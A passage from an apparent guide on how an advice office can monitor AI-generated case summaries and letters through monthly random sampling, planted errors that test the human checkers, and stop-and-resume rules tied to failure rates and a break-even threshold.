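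The office also needs to sample its current work, since the saved cases will gradually become less typical. Each month, a caseworker could compare 30 randomly chosen summaries with their originals. At $5 each, this costs $150, compared with $2,500 for checking all 500. If 4 or more of the 30 fail at grade 2 or worse, the office stops using summaries unchecked. If the true failure rate is 4%, this rule would cause a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the rate rose to 20%, the rule would have an 88% chance of catching the increase in the first month.

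For letters and calculations, caseworkers already check every output, so they only need to record the errors they find. A fall in recorded errors could mean that the model has improved or that the checks have got worse. The office could find out which by planting ten errors a month, with the same safeguard as for planted verdicts. A checker who catches 90% of errors would miss four or more of the ten only about 1% of the time, so four misses would be a good reason to change how the office checks.

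If an output causes a grade 4 failure, such as a missed court deadline, caseworkers should immediately stop using that kind of output unchecked, whatever the monthly count. One named person should have the authority to order this without waiting for a meeting. Caseworkers should also report odd answers to that person, since users' reports helped Anthropic find its faults.

Once the office stops unchecked use, caseworkers check every summary until the office has found the cause and run a new test. If no more than 5 of 100 new summaries fail, the upper end of the 95% interval is at most about 11%, which is below the break-even rate of 12.5%. The office can then resume unchecked use if the new test contains no grade 4 failures and the costs in the original comparison still hold.
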